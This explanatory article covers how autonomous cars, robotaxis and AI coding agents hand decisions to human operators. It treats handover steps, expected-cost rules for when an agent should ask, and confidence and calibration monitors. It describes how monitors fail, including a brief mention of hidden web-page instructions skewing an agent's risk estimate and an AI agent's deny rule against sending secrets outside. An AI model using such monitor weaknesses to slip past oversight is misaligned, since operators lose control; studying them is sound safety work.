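# Monitoring Autonomous Systems So That Control Can Be Handed to a Person

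## What handing over control involves

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for long stretches without instructions from a person. Occasionally, a person should make a decision instead of the system, because the situation is unfamiliar or the consequences are hard to undo. A *handover* is the transfer of that decision, or of continuing control, from the system to a person. The *operator* is the person who can make the decision when asked, take control, or stop the system. The *monitor* is the component that checks the system's decisions and determines whether an operator is needed. It may be a fixed rule, a statistical test or a second AI model.

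Handing control between machines and people is an older idea than modern AI. In supervisory control, which is used in industrial plants and remotely operated machines, a process may run by itself while a person occasionally checks and corrects it, or a machine may carry out one instruction, report back and wait for the next. Around 2000, researchers working on robots and software assistants studied machines that could refer a decision to a person in the middle of a task. The field called this adjustable autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes whether and when to transfer control as arguably the field's fundamental research problem.

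Rules for handing over control then became law for automated cars. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions under which a car may drive itself on a motorway and return the task to its driver. The original text, which took effect on 22 January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited automated driving to 60 km/h, while the amended text allows up to 130 km/h. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The same problem now also arises with *software agents*, which are AI models that use tools to do things such as run commands or send messages.

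### Three examples

A private car with an automated lane keeping system hands over the whole task of driving. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the system as technology that performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. The operator is the driver, who may look away from the road but must stay in the seat, belted and available. The United Nations regulation calls the car's request to hand over control a transition demand. The car must issue one for expected events, such as a motorway exit, and for unexpected ones, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen off a truck. If the driver does nothing, the car begins to slow to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins before starting this manoeuvre,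 unless there is a severe failure.

Few people own a car with "eyes-off" driving. TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) names Ford, General Motors and Honda among the companies planning one, but also cites executives and experts who think that passing control back and forth is unworkable or unsafe. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the German pioneers are pulling back, with BMW dropping its system from this year's revised 7 Series. It attributes this to high cost, weak demand and slow regulation, so the pullback is little evidence either way of how well drivers take over.

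Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs operators who answer questions from the cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car might send an operator a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. In harder cases the operator proposes a path. The car keeps using data from its own sensors while it waits, and the situation may clear up before an answer arrives. If it does not, the car may stop where its software calculates that stopping is safest, and in some cases a roadside crew has to retrieve it.

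The last example is a software agent that writes and runs code for a developer. The developer is the operator, and the agent usually hands over only the decision to permit a single action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking for permission before anything irreversible, such as deleting files or sending an email, but generally not before reading files or searching the web. If the developer is away, an agent with the simplest design waits without running the command. This is often harmless, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

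A system's *fallback* is what it does by itself when no operator answers before the deadline. The car makes a controlled stop, the taxi carries on carefully or pulls up, and the agent waits.

### Who starts it, and what passes to the person

A system can request a decision from a person when its confidence is low, as the taxi in front of the cones does. This method depends on *calibration*, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model reports 90 per cent confidence on each of a hundred decisions, about ninety of them are right. A badly calibrated model can report high confidence in a wrong decision and therefore send no request.

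A separate monitor can catch some of those cases because it doesn't rely on the system's own confidence. For example, a rule can hold back every command that deletes files, even when the agent is confident that the deletion is wise. But a monitor covers only the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated or trained it on.

An *interruption* is a pause, redirection or stop that the operator starts without being asked, as when the driver of the motorway car brakes. *Interruptibility* is the property that an operator can do this at any point and that the system does not work against it. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for the operator to be able to reverse what the agent has done. Interruption requires somebody to be watching. A driver reading email is not watching, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the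 company's remote staff do not continuously monitor the vehicles, so they depend almost entirely on the car sending a request.

How much control passes to the person also matters. In an *approval*, the operator allows or refuses one proposed action before it runs, and the system carries on with everything else. A transfer of continuing control demands much more. The driver has to take over steering, speed and attention to traffic together, after some minutes of doing something else, and then keep driving. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds before the fallback may start.

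The line between advice and control is harder to draw. In *remote assistance*, a person advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself, while in *remote driving*, the person steers it from afar. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, only staff whose advice the system can use or reject. Koopman rejects the distinction as Waymo draws it in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light completes part of the driving task and so fills a driving role. Calling the answer just one more input doesn't change this, in his view, because an accelerator pedal has also been one input among many to a car's computer for decades.

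This dispute depends largely on whether the system could reject bad advice. It plausibly could if the advice is a proposed path, since the car can check the path against the obstacles it detects. This is more doubtful if the advice answers a question of fact, because the car could not determine the answer itself and so has little to check the response against.

### The steps of a handover

However it starts, a handover that the system or its monitor initiates runs through the same sequence:

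1. Something goes wrong or becomes unclear.
2. The monitor detects it.
3. The system sends a request.
4. The operator notices the request.
5. The operator understands the situation.
6. The operator decides.
7. The operator acts, by answering, pressing a button or taking the wheel.
8. Control returns to the system, at once or later.

The delay between one event in this list and another is a *latency*. The *time budget* is the time left before the decision is due, divided among the steps. To guarantee that the steps fit the budget, a designer needs *bounded latency*, meaning a delay with a stated upper limit that the design guarantees. A typical or average delay is not enough, since half of all answers take longer than the median. A designer cannot guarantee that a driver will look up within a given number of seconds, but can limit how long the system waits before starting its fallback.

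A handover can fail because of one wrong answer, as happened in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Waymo had already recalled its vehicles the month before. Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that school year when its taxis illegally passed school buses, The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

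The car stopped and sent a sensible question to a person, who answered it. The handover failed only because the agent misunderstood what was in front of the car.

The exchange could also have failed at other points. If the software had mistaken the bus for a delivery van, it would not have sent a question, and even a careful agent in Michigan could not have helped. The question could also have gone to an unattended screen. A correct "Yes" could have arrived after the car had moved off, or the system could have received it and rejected it. The case also bears on Koopman's complaint, because the car drove on after one wrong answer from a person, even though it remained formally in control throughout.

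Six steps lie between the problem and the operator's action (numbers 2 to 7 above). If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole handover succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because real steps are not independent. A tired operator, for example, is likely to be slow both to notice the problem and to understand it.

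### Giving control back

The last step gets less attention than the others, but it is central to Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. Herrmann defines an intervention as a user action that *temporarily* changes the behaviour of an automated process. The change lapses after a set time or a certain event, and the automation resumes. An intervention therefore differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which permanently alters the system.

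His best example is the brake assistant in trucks. When cars joining a motorway cut in close ahead, the assistant brakes when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a fixed period, and signalled when it came back on, would prevent them from forgetting. If drivers pressed the button at every motorway entrance, the assistant should probably be reconfigured.

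Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, chiefly the effort of planning:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, or rejects one outcome | A driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or changes one decision | A driver steers until the car is past a construction site |
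| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present case | A driver lowers the car's speed through a scenic landscape |
| 4 | Changes a rule in order to learn from the effect | A householder raises a heating alarm's threshold to see whether the alarm was necessary |
| 5 | Changes rules for a future period | A householder reduces the garden watering for some days |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes and allows for side effects | A householder delays several power-hungry appliances until the sun is back |

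The levels come from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions. Herrmann has not tested them, and he notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he proposes. The levels are useful mainly as a reminder that a person can do more than let the system run or shut it off.

Unlike the truck's system, the motorway car's does not take control back by itself. Under the United Nations regulation, only a deliberate action by the driver can activate the lane keeping system. After a fallback stop, the system switches off, the car does not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. The truck's design guards against a safety aid staying off unnoticed, while the car's guards against the vehicle driving off when its occupant is asleep, ill or unaware of who is in charge.

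### The monitor's two errors

A *missed handover* is a decision that should have gone to a person but did not. A *needless handover* occurs when a decision is referred to a person or blocked, even though the system would have got it right. These are false negatives and false positives, respectively.

Most monitors produce some kind of score and act when it passes a threshold, so reducing false alarms usually increases missed problems, and vice versa. Herrmann gives the example of an AI system that monitors a factory pump and recommends replacing it when the pressure fluctuates too much. Systems like this often give false alarms when they are new, so the plant operator considers raising the threshold. A higher threshold will produce fewer alarms, but some of the alarms it removes may be true ones, because a healthy pump can sometimes fluctuate as much as a failing one. The operator can at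 least check whether the new threshold would have caught past cases in which the pump did fail.

Asking a person needlessly and failing to ask when necessary rarely do equal harm. A needless request takes a few seconds of a developer's time, while a missed one may let the system delete the only copy of a file. Asking about nearly everything is also risky, because a developer who has allowed fifty harmless commands in a row is unlikely to read the fifty-first with much care. Past some point, extra requests may lead the developer to approve harmful commands without noticing.

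Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the monitor needs a signal that better separates the cases that need a person from those that don't. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes one attempt, in which the planner weighs its uncertainty against what the scene physically allows. For example, if a robot is uncertain between two ways of picking up a cup but one is impossible, it can use the other without calling a person.

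## Choosing which decisions go to a person

Before building a monitor, someone has to choose which decisions it should send to a person. The simplest rule is a list of fixed categories. For example, a developer might require a coding agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, affects other people, exceeds its authority or spends more than $50. A more flexible rule is to weigh, for each decision, the burden of asking against the loss that asking would prevent.

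### Fixed categories

Published lists of decisions to refer to a person look similar. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, expects organisations to set checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, and gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples. Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent refer an action to a person if a rule prohibits it outright, if the agent is unsure whether it may go ahead, or if the action is irreversible, even if it appears to comply with every rule.

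If a system asks a person only about the actions on a list, any action the list's author forgot goes through without a question. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an order of checks that avoids this problem. The system first blocks whatever matches a deny rule, then allows whatever matches a rule for low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. The designer sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do.

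Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has deny rules of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent's automatic checker should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

In driving, a category of decisions can be defined by a limit on a measurement. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) simulates a car that either a human or an automated driver can control, and suggests limits on measurements such as speed and distance to other vehicles. When the car breaks a limit, a separate program chooses who drives next. The program may keep the current driver, so the limit determines only when it makes that choice.

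The main strength of fixed categories is that nobody has to estimate a probability. A developer can write them before the system has run, ordinary code can enforce many of them, and an auditor can check that it did. They still work when somebody has tricked the agent into classifying a harmful action as harmless.

The main weakness of rules that refer decisions to a person by type of action is that they ignore how likely a mistake is. If a rule covered all deletions, an agent that deletes its own temporary files a hundred times a day would send a hundred requests, nearly all of them needless. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. A car cannot take back a lane change, so a rule that referred every irreversible action to the driver would cover almost all of driving. The United Nations regulation for automated motorway driving avoids this by naming particular events instead.

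Categories can also miss harmful actions. An agent with a limit of $50 per purchase can make ten purchases of $49. It may have permission to read a customer file and to post on a website, and do serious damage by combining the two. A command to run a script looks the same whether the script prints a report or empties a database. Finer categories would catch some of these cases, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns that a very fine classification becomes a burden to maintain, while a very coarse one blocks safe actions.

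### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an agent is about to run a command. Let p be the chance that the command is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong command runs. If the agent runs the command without asking a person, the expected loss is pL.

Asking costs c, which includes the person's time and the interruption to whatever else they were doing. The person catches a wrong command with probability h. A wrong command therefore still gets through with probability p(1 − h), and the expected cost of asking is c + p(1 − h)L. Asking is cheaper when

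c + p(1 − h)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × h × L > c.

The agent should ask when p is above c/(hL).

For example, let c be $2, the cost of about a minute of a well-paid developer's time, and let L be $1,000, the cost of about a day of repair work. If the developer catches 90 per cent of wrong commands (h = 0.9), the threshold is 2/(0.9 × 1,000), or 0.22 per cent, so the agent should ask when the chance that the command is wrong exceeds about one in 450. If h is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in a study Anthropic reported, the threshold rises to 1.47 per cent, or about one in 68.

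A higher threshold does not make a command safer. Suppose a command has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and running it without asking has an expected cost of $10. Asking the careful developer reduces this to $3, made up of $2 for the question and $1 for the mistakes that still get through. Asking the inattentive one raises it to $10.64, so the question costs more than it saves. Without the question, the designer still has a $10 risk to deal with, perhaps by running the command on a copy of the data first or by making the request easier to judge.

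The formula also treats h as a constant, although h probably falls as requests become more frequent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for the special case in which the person always catches the error, so h is 1. The agent asks when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. With the figures above, it should ask unless it is at least 99.8 per cent sure. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost. Even a small bias can matter a great deal when L is large. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by half a percentage point would ask only when its true accuracy fell below 99.3 per cent, so it would tolerate an error rate of 0.7 per cent instead of 0.2.

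One approach is to explain the tradeoffs to the agent and let it decide which decisions to refer to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well this works with eight language models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told it how accurate a simple prediction was in cases of that type. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or refer it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate the stated accuracy at which each model would refer half its decisions.

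This implicit threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100 per cent, so according to the fitted line, the model would refer more than half of its decisions even when the prediction was certain to be right. The size of a model did not predict its threshold.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, barely improved, from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent correct choices. When it could also reason at length before answering, it reached 78.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent with both changes. Training the Qwen model on worked calculations brought it to almost 100 per cent, but it fell to about 84 per cent when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, because the model made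 one up.

Newer models may do better. Still, although p is hard to estimate, comparing it with c/(hL) is simple arithmetic that ordinary code does without error, so there is little reason to leave the comparison to a language model.

### When the person refuses a good action

So far the person's only possible mistake has been to let a wrong command through. A person can also refuse a command that was fine. Let r be the chance of this, and G the cost of losing or delaying a good action. Asking now has a further expected cost of (1 − p)rG, and the agent should ask when

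p > (c + rG) / (hL + rG).

If the developer refuses 5 per cent of good commands and each refusal costs $40, rG is $2, equal to the cost of the question. This roughly doubles the threshold, from 0.22 to 0.44 per cent for the careful developer and from 1.47 to 2.90 per cent for the inattentive one.

Asking the person can then do harm even if c is zero. The threshold is still above zero because, for a very safe command, the person is more likely to refuse it wrongly than to catch a real error.

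*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a more reliable senior one. At the end of the task, the junior should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the senior is right 99 per cent of the time and escalating costs 0.2 per cent of the loss, the junior should escalate when its chance is below 98.8 per cent. Earlier in the task it should escalate somewhat more readily, because finishing the work would also cost money.

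The two formulas differ because the helper has a different role in each. A senior agent replaces the junior's answer with its own, while a person who approves commands can only let them run or stop them. A remote assistant who tells a taxi which lane is closed is more like the senior agent. In such cases the designer should compare how often the person and the system answer that kind of question correctly, since a person looking at a small video image may do worse than the car.

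### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An agent can also drop an action without asking anyone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyses this choice and describes LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

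Each of the three options has one value if the user wants the service and another if not. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two values, weighted by the probability that the user wants the service. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against this probability, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the current probability.

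The line for acting rises from left to right, because a draft appointment is useful when the user wants it and annoying otherwise, while the line for doing nothing falls. Asking is usually a compromise, because a question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but slower than making a wanted one. Its line is therefore often the highest in the middle, which produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

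Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants one and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants one and 0.7 if not. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 27 per cent, ask if it is between 27 and 78 per cent, and act if it is above 78 per cent. If questions were so annoying that asking was worth only 0.4 in both cases, the program should never ask.

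The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should act only at a higher probability. It should act at a lower probability if the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. A larger screen also lowers the threshold, since an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user was looking at.

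His probability concerns what the user wants, while p is the chance that an action is wrong, but the same reasoning applies to a software agent. Its equivalent of doing nothing is to block the command without asking. This costs nothing if the command was wrong and G if it was good, so the expected cost is (1 − p)G. With the same figures as before (c = $2, L = $1,000, r = 5 per cent and G = $40), the cheapest choice depends on p as follows:

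| Chance that the person catches a wrong command | Run it | Ask | Block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | p below 0.44% | 0.44% to 26% | p above 26% |
| 0.136 | p below 2.9% | 2.9% to 4.0% | p above 4.0% |

Asking an attentive person is worthwhile across a wide range of risks, but that range almost disappears when the person is inattentive, and the designer might as well choose between running and blocking. The exact limits depend on the invented figures, but the narrowing mostly does not, because a person who rarely catches errors adds little to either alternative.

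### When nobody knows p or L

One objection is that designers rarely know p or L. No one has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular command is wrong, and the loss from a leaked password could range from nothing to the ruin of a company. If designers guess both values, the formula's result is still a guess, though it may look more scientific.

Often, however, a rough estimate is enough, because the designer needs to know only which side of the threshold a decision is on. Suppose a team sorts possible losses into bands of about $10, $1,000 and $100,000, and the chance of error into bands of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. If asking costs $2 and the person catches half of all errors, the expected saving from a question is:

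| Loss if wrong | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.005 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| $1,000 | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |
| $100,000 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |

Asking is never worth $2 in the top row and always worth it in the bottom row, so the team can allow the cheap actions and ask about the very expensive ones. It needs to estimate p only for the middle row, and only well enough to tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred.

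This also explains why fixed categories work as well as they do. The rule "ask before anything irreversible" roughly picks out the bottom row. It works badly for the agent's temporary files, because deleting them is irreversible but belongs in the top row.

Horvitz notes that designers or users can also set thresholds directly, without calculating expected values. LookOut let users enter either the values of the outcomes or the two thresholds. A threshold set by feel still implies how much errors cost, and a designer can work backwards to check whether that figure is plausible. For example, if c is $2 and h is 0.9, a rule that an agent must ask before every email makes sense only if p × L is above about $2.22. If one email in a thousand is wrong, a wrong email would have to cost more than about $2,200 on average. That may be reasonable for messages to customers but far too high for messages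 to a colleague at the next desk.

The reply is weaker when the worst loss is enormous and very unlikely. The answer depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody can check, and changing either by a factor of ten can reverse the answer. The reply is also weak if an attacker can influence the estimate of p, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Deny rules are safer for such actions, so a sensible design keeps a short list of actions the agent may never take by itself and uses the expected-cost rule for ordinary decisions.

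### Several agents and one person

An agent often asks a question because it lacks a fact, not because it needs permission. The value of the question is then how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's choice. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases a rule on this. The agent considers the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and compares the average result with what it expects from acting now. It asks only if the gain exceeds the burden of asking. Under this rule, a question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action.

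This method does better than a single confidence threshold when the stakes vary. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. Asking a person whenever confidence is below 90 per cent would ignore that difference. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it applies the same penalty to every question in a given setting, and that assumption fails when several agents need the same person, because one agent's question can delay the answer to another's.

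*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Its example is a procurement manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent is missing one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each of a series of equal time periods, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of *independent work*, which doesn't need the missing fact. A central controller decides what each agent does, when to send its question and which question the manager should answer.

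The manager is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question. After asking, an agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The controller's objective is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

Searching becomes less attractive with every failure. In this model, p is the chance that the records contain the answer at all, not the chance of an error, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

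q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The denominator is the probability of failing k times in a row, either because the answer isn't there or because the searches missed it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. It falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

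An agent with nothing else to do should therefore keep searching until it has failed a certain number of times, then ask the manager. That number depends heavily on how bad it is to interrupt the manager. In one example, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, after three failures if it is 8 times as bad, and after six if it is 60 times as bad.

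An agent that has other work may do better to ask earlier, even though it seems to be in less of a hurry. Searching takes a period it could have spent working, but it can keep working while it waits for the manager to answer. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, a single search would settle whether it is, and the manager is available half the time. Let a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search a penalty of 0.1. If the agent has no other work, the average total penalty is 3.10 for searching first and 3.30 for asking first. With one unit of work left, it is 3.60 for searching first and 3.55 for asking first. Asking first is then better overall, even though it raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

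The difference of 0.05 is small, and the reversal happens only in part of the range of costs. Still, it shows that an agent that asks few questions is not necessarily well designed.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with several agents, no score computed from one task alone can always give the best order for sending questions to the manager. This includes the natural choice, a score based on a question's urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. In their example, the manager is always available. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10 per cent chance. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135.

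The order changes when we add task C, which is even less urgent and can get its answer only from the manager. The manager should now answer B first, at a cost of 7.360, compared with 7.650 for answering A first. Agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which frees the manager for C. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both have to wait. Nothing about A or B has changed, so giving each task a fixed score could not produce both orders.

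Calculating the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing the manager. The extra cost of sharing is the *pairwise price* for those two tasks. Suppose two agents can only wait for a manager who is available half the time, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. The task with the lower delay cost goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the pairwise price is 2. The controller estimates the total future cost of a plan by adding the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all pairs, and in each period it picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

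The pairwise prices can be used to calculate c in the earlier rule. The value of c is small if no other agent is waiting and much larger if the question holds up three others.

The researchers compared this method with the exact optimum on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. Its cost averaged 0.07 per cent above the optimum and was 1.87 per cent above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18 per cent lower than when always asking about the most urgent task, 29 per cent lower than when searching once and then asking, and 31 per cent lower than when asking in random order.

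Most of this saving comes from deciding well for each agent separately. A version without the pairwise prices, which treated each agent independently, cost only about 1 per cent more on average than the full method. The prices matter more with larger groups, and they saved 12 per cent with 48 tasks. For a developer with three agents, a good rule for each agent alone is probably enough.

A smaller trial used real language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. When searches were expensive and the manager was rarely available, the pairwise prices saved 11 per cent on average. The savings varied so much among the ten cases that this average means little on its own, but it is close to the model's prediction of 9 per cent. When the manager was always available and searches were still expensive, the pairwise prices saved nothing.

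All of these results assume that every answer and every fact found by a search is correct, which sets h to 1 in the expected-cost rule. The model therefore excludes wrong answers like the one the Waymo taxi received in Austin. It also excludes the option of acting on a best guess and repairing the work later, which a coding agent should often do.

The controller also has to know the chances of finding answers and of reaching the manager. Wang and colleagues tested wrong estimates of these chances on 144 of the four-task cases. Results averaged less than 1 per cent from the optimum, but one case was 10 per cent above it. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability by 20 percentage points, the simpler version without pairwise prices did better. The model also treats the manager's availability in each period as independent, but a real manager who has just answered one question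 is likely to be there for the next.

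## Detecting that a decision needs a person

The expected-cost rule needs an estimate of the chance that a decision is wrong. Monitors can rarely observe an error before it does harm, so they check for signs that tend to accompany errors. These include a breached operating limit, low confidence, disagreement between models, an unfamiliar input, an outcome that differs from the prediction, and a lack of progress.

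### Operating limits

A designer can specify the conditions under which a system may work alone and write a rule for each one. The motorway car, for example, requests a handover when the lane markings are missing. A coding agent might have a limit on how many files one command may change. Each check compares a measurement with a limit, so it takes almost no time.

Rules miss dangers that nobody anticipated, and they also fail when the measurement is wrong. If the car's camera software mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking, the rule about missing markings won't trigger. It is also hard to tell from a broken limit what the consequences will be. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, describe earlier robot monitors that checked for departures from design assumptions or tracked the robot's "vitals". They point out that neither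 kind predicts whether a problem will affect the task.

### The model's own confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest probability is a simple measure of its confidence. A language model does the same for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A monitor can also estimate confidence from the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, or from the *entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is high when the probability is spread over many options. Two options at 50 per cent each have an entropy of 1 bit, while options at 99 and 1 per cent have about 0.08 bits.

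These measures catch decisions for which the model rates several options about equally. They also produce false alarms, because a language model may rate two wordings of the same correct answer about equally.

A confidence threshold is only as good as the model's calibration. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a designer sorts past decisions into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

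ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of decisions in group g, and N is the total. Suppose a model made 100 decisions:

| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points. A designer who trusted the stated figures and flagged only decisions below 85 per cent would expect 6 errors among the 60 unflagged decisions, but there would be 12.

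A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence, its ECE is zero, but any threshold flags either every decision or none. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* therefore treats ECE as a warning sign and recommends the *Brier score* as the target. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always reports 80 per cent scores 0.16. A model that reports 95 per cent on half its decisions and 65 per cent on the rest, and is right at those rates, also has an ECE of zero but scores about 0.14.

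### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration measured on past decisions holds only for similar ones. If a classifier is trained to recognise cars, vans, lorries and buses, its four probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so it will give one of those answers even for a horse-drawn carriage. If the carriage has the features that distinguished vans from the other three in training, the answer may be "van" with 97 per cent confidence. That number reflects how much better "van" fits than the other three classes, but all four may fit badly.

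A confidence threshold of 90 per cent misses this error. Raising it to 98 per cent would catch the error, but would also flag every correct decision with a score below 98 per cent. If errors have confidence scores as high as those of correct decisions, no threshold can separate them.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* simulates this problem by giving some failing cases the confidence signals of successful ones. As these cases rose from zero to 30 per cent of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The system also asked for help less often, in 37 per cent of cases instead of 47, so someone who judged the monitor by its number of requests would have thought it was improving.

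### Updating confidence during a task

With the same paper's method, *Bayesian self-escalation* (August 2026), a small model can hand over to a stronger model, not a person, while still writing its answer.

The method estimates the chance that the small model will succeed, starting from its past success rate on such tasks and updating the estimate after every token. Suppose the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next token's entropy is twice as common in successful answers as in failed ones, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If the following token's entropy is four times as common in failed answers, the odds drop to 0.75 to 1, or about 43 per cent. The system learns these ratios from past answers marked right or wrong, and it hands over when the estimate falls below a threshold.

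The paper proves that, at the threshold where finishing alone and handing over cost the same, bad estimates add at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of success, where L is the loss from a wrong answer. If L is $1,000 and the average gap is 2 percentage points, the extra cost is at most $20 per decision. The paper therefore recommends improving calibration before refining the decision rule.

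Its real-model test used two Qwen coding models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3 per cent alone and the large one 80.9 per cent. Together they solved 74.7 per cent and used 2 per cent fewer tokens than the small model alone. The small model handed over 37 per cent of tasks, on average 29 per cent of the way through its answer. Letting it finish every answer before deciding took 41 per cent more tokens than the small model alone, for about the same accuracy. Token counts understate the computing needs of both methods, because each token from the larger model takes more computation.

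The estimate distinguished successful answers from failed ones moderately well. In randomly chosen pairs of one successful and one failed answer, the final estimate was higher for the successful one 76 per cent of the time. Early in the answer, this figure was 51 per cent, barely better than chance, so an early handover saves more work but relies on weaker evidence.

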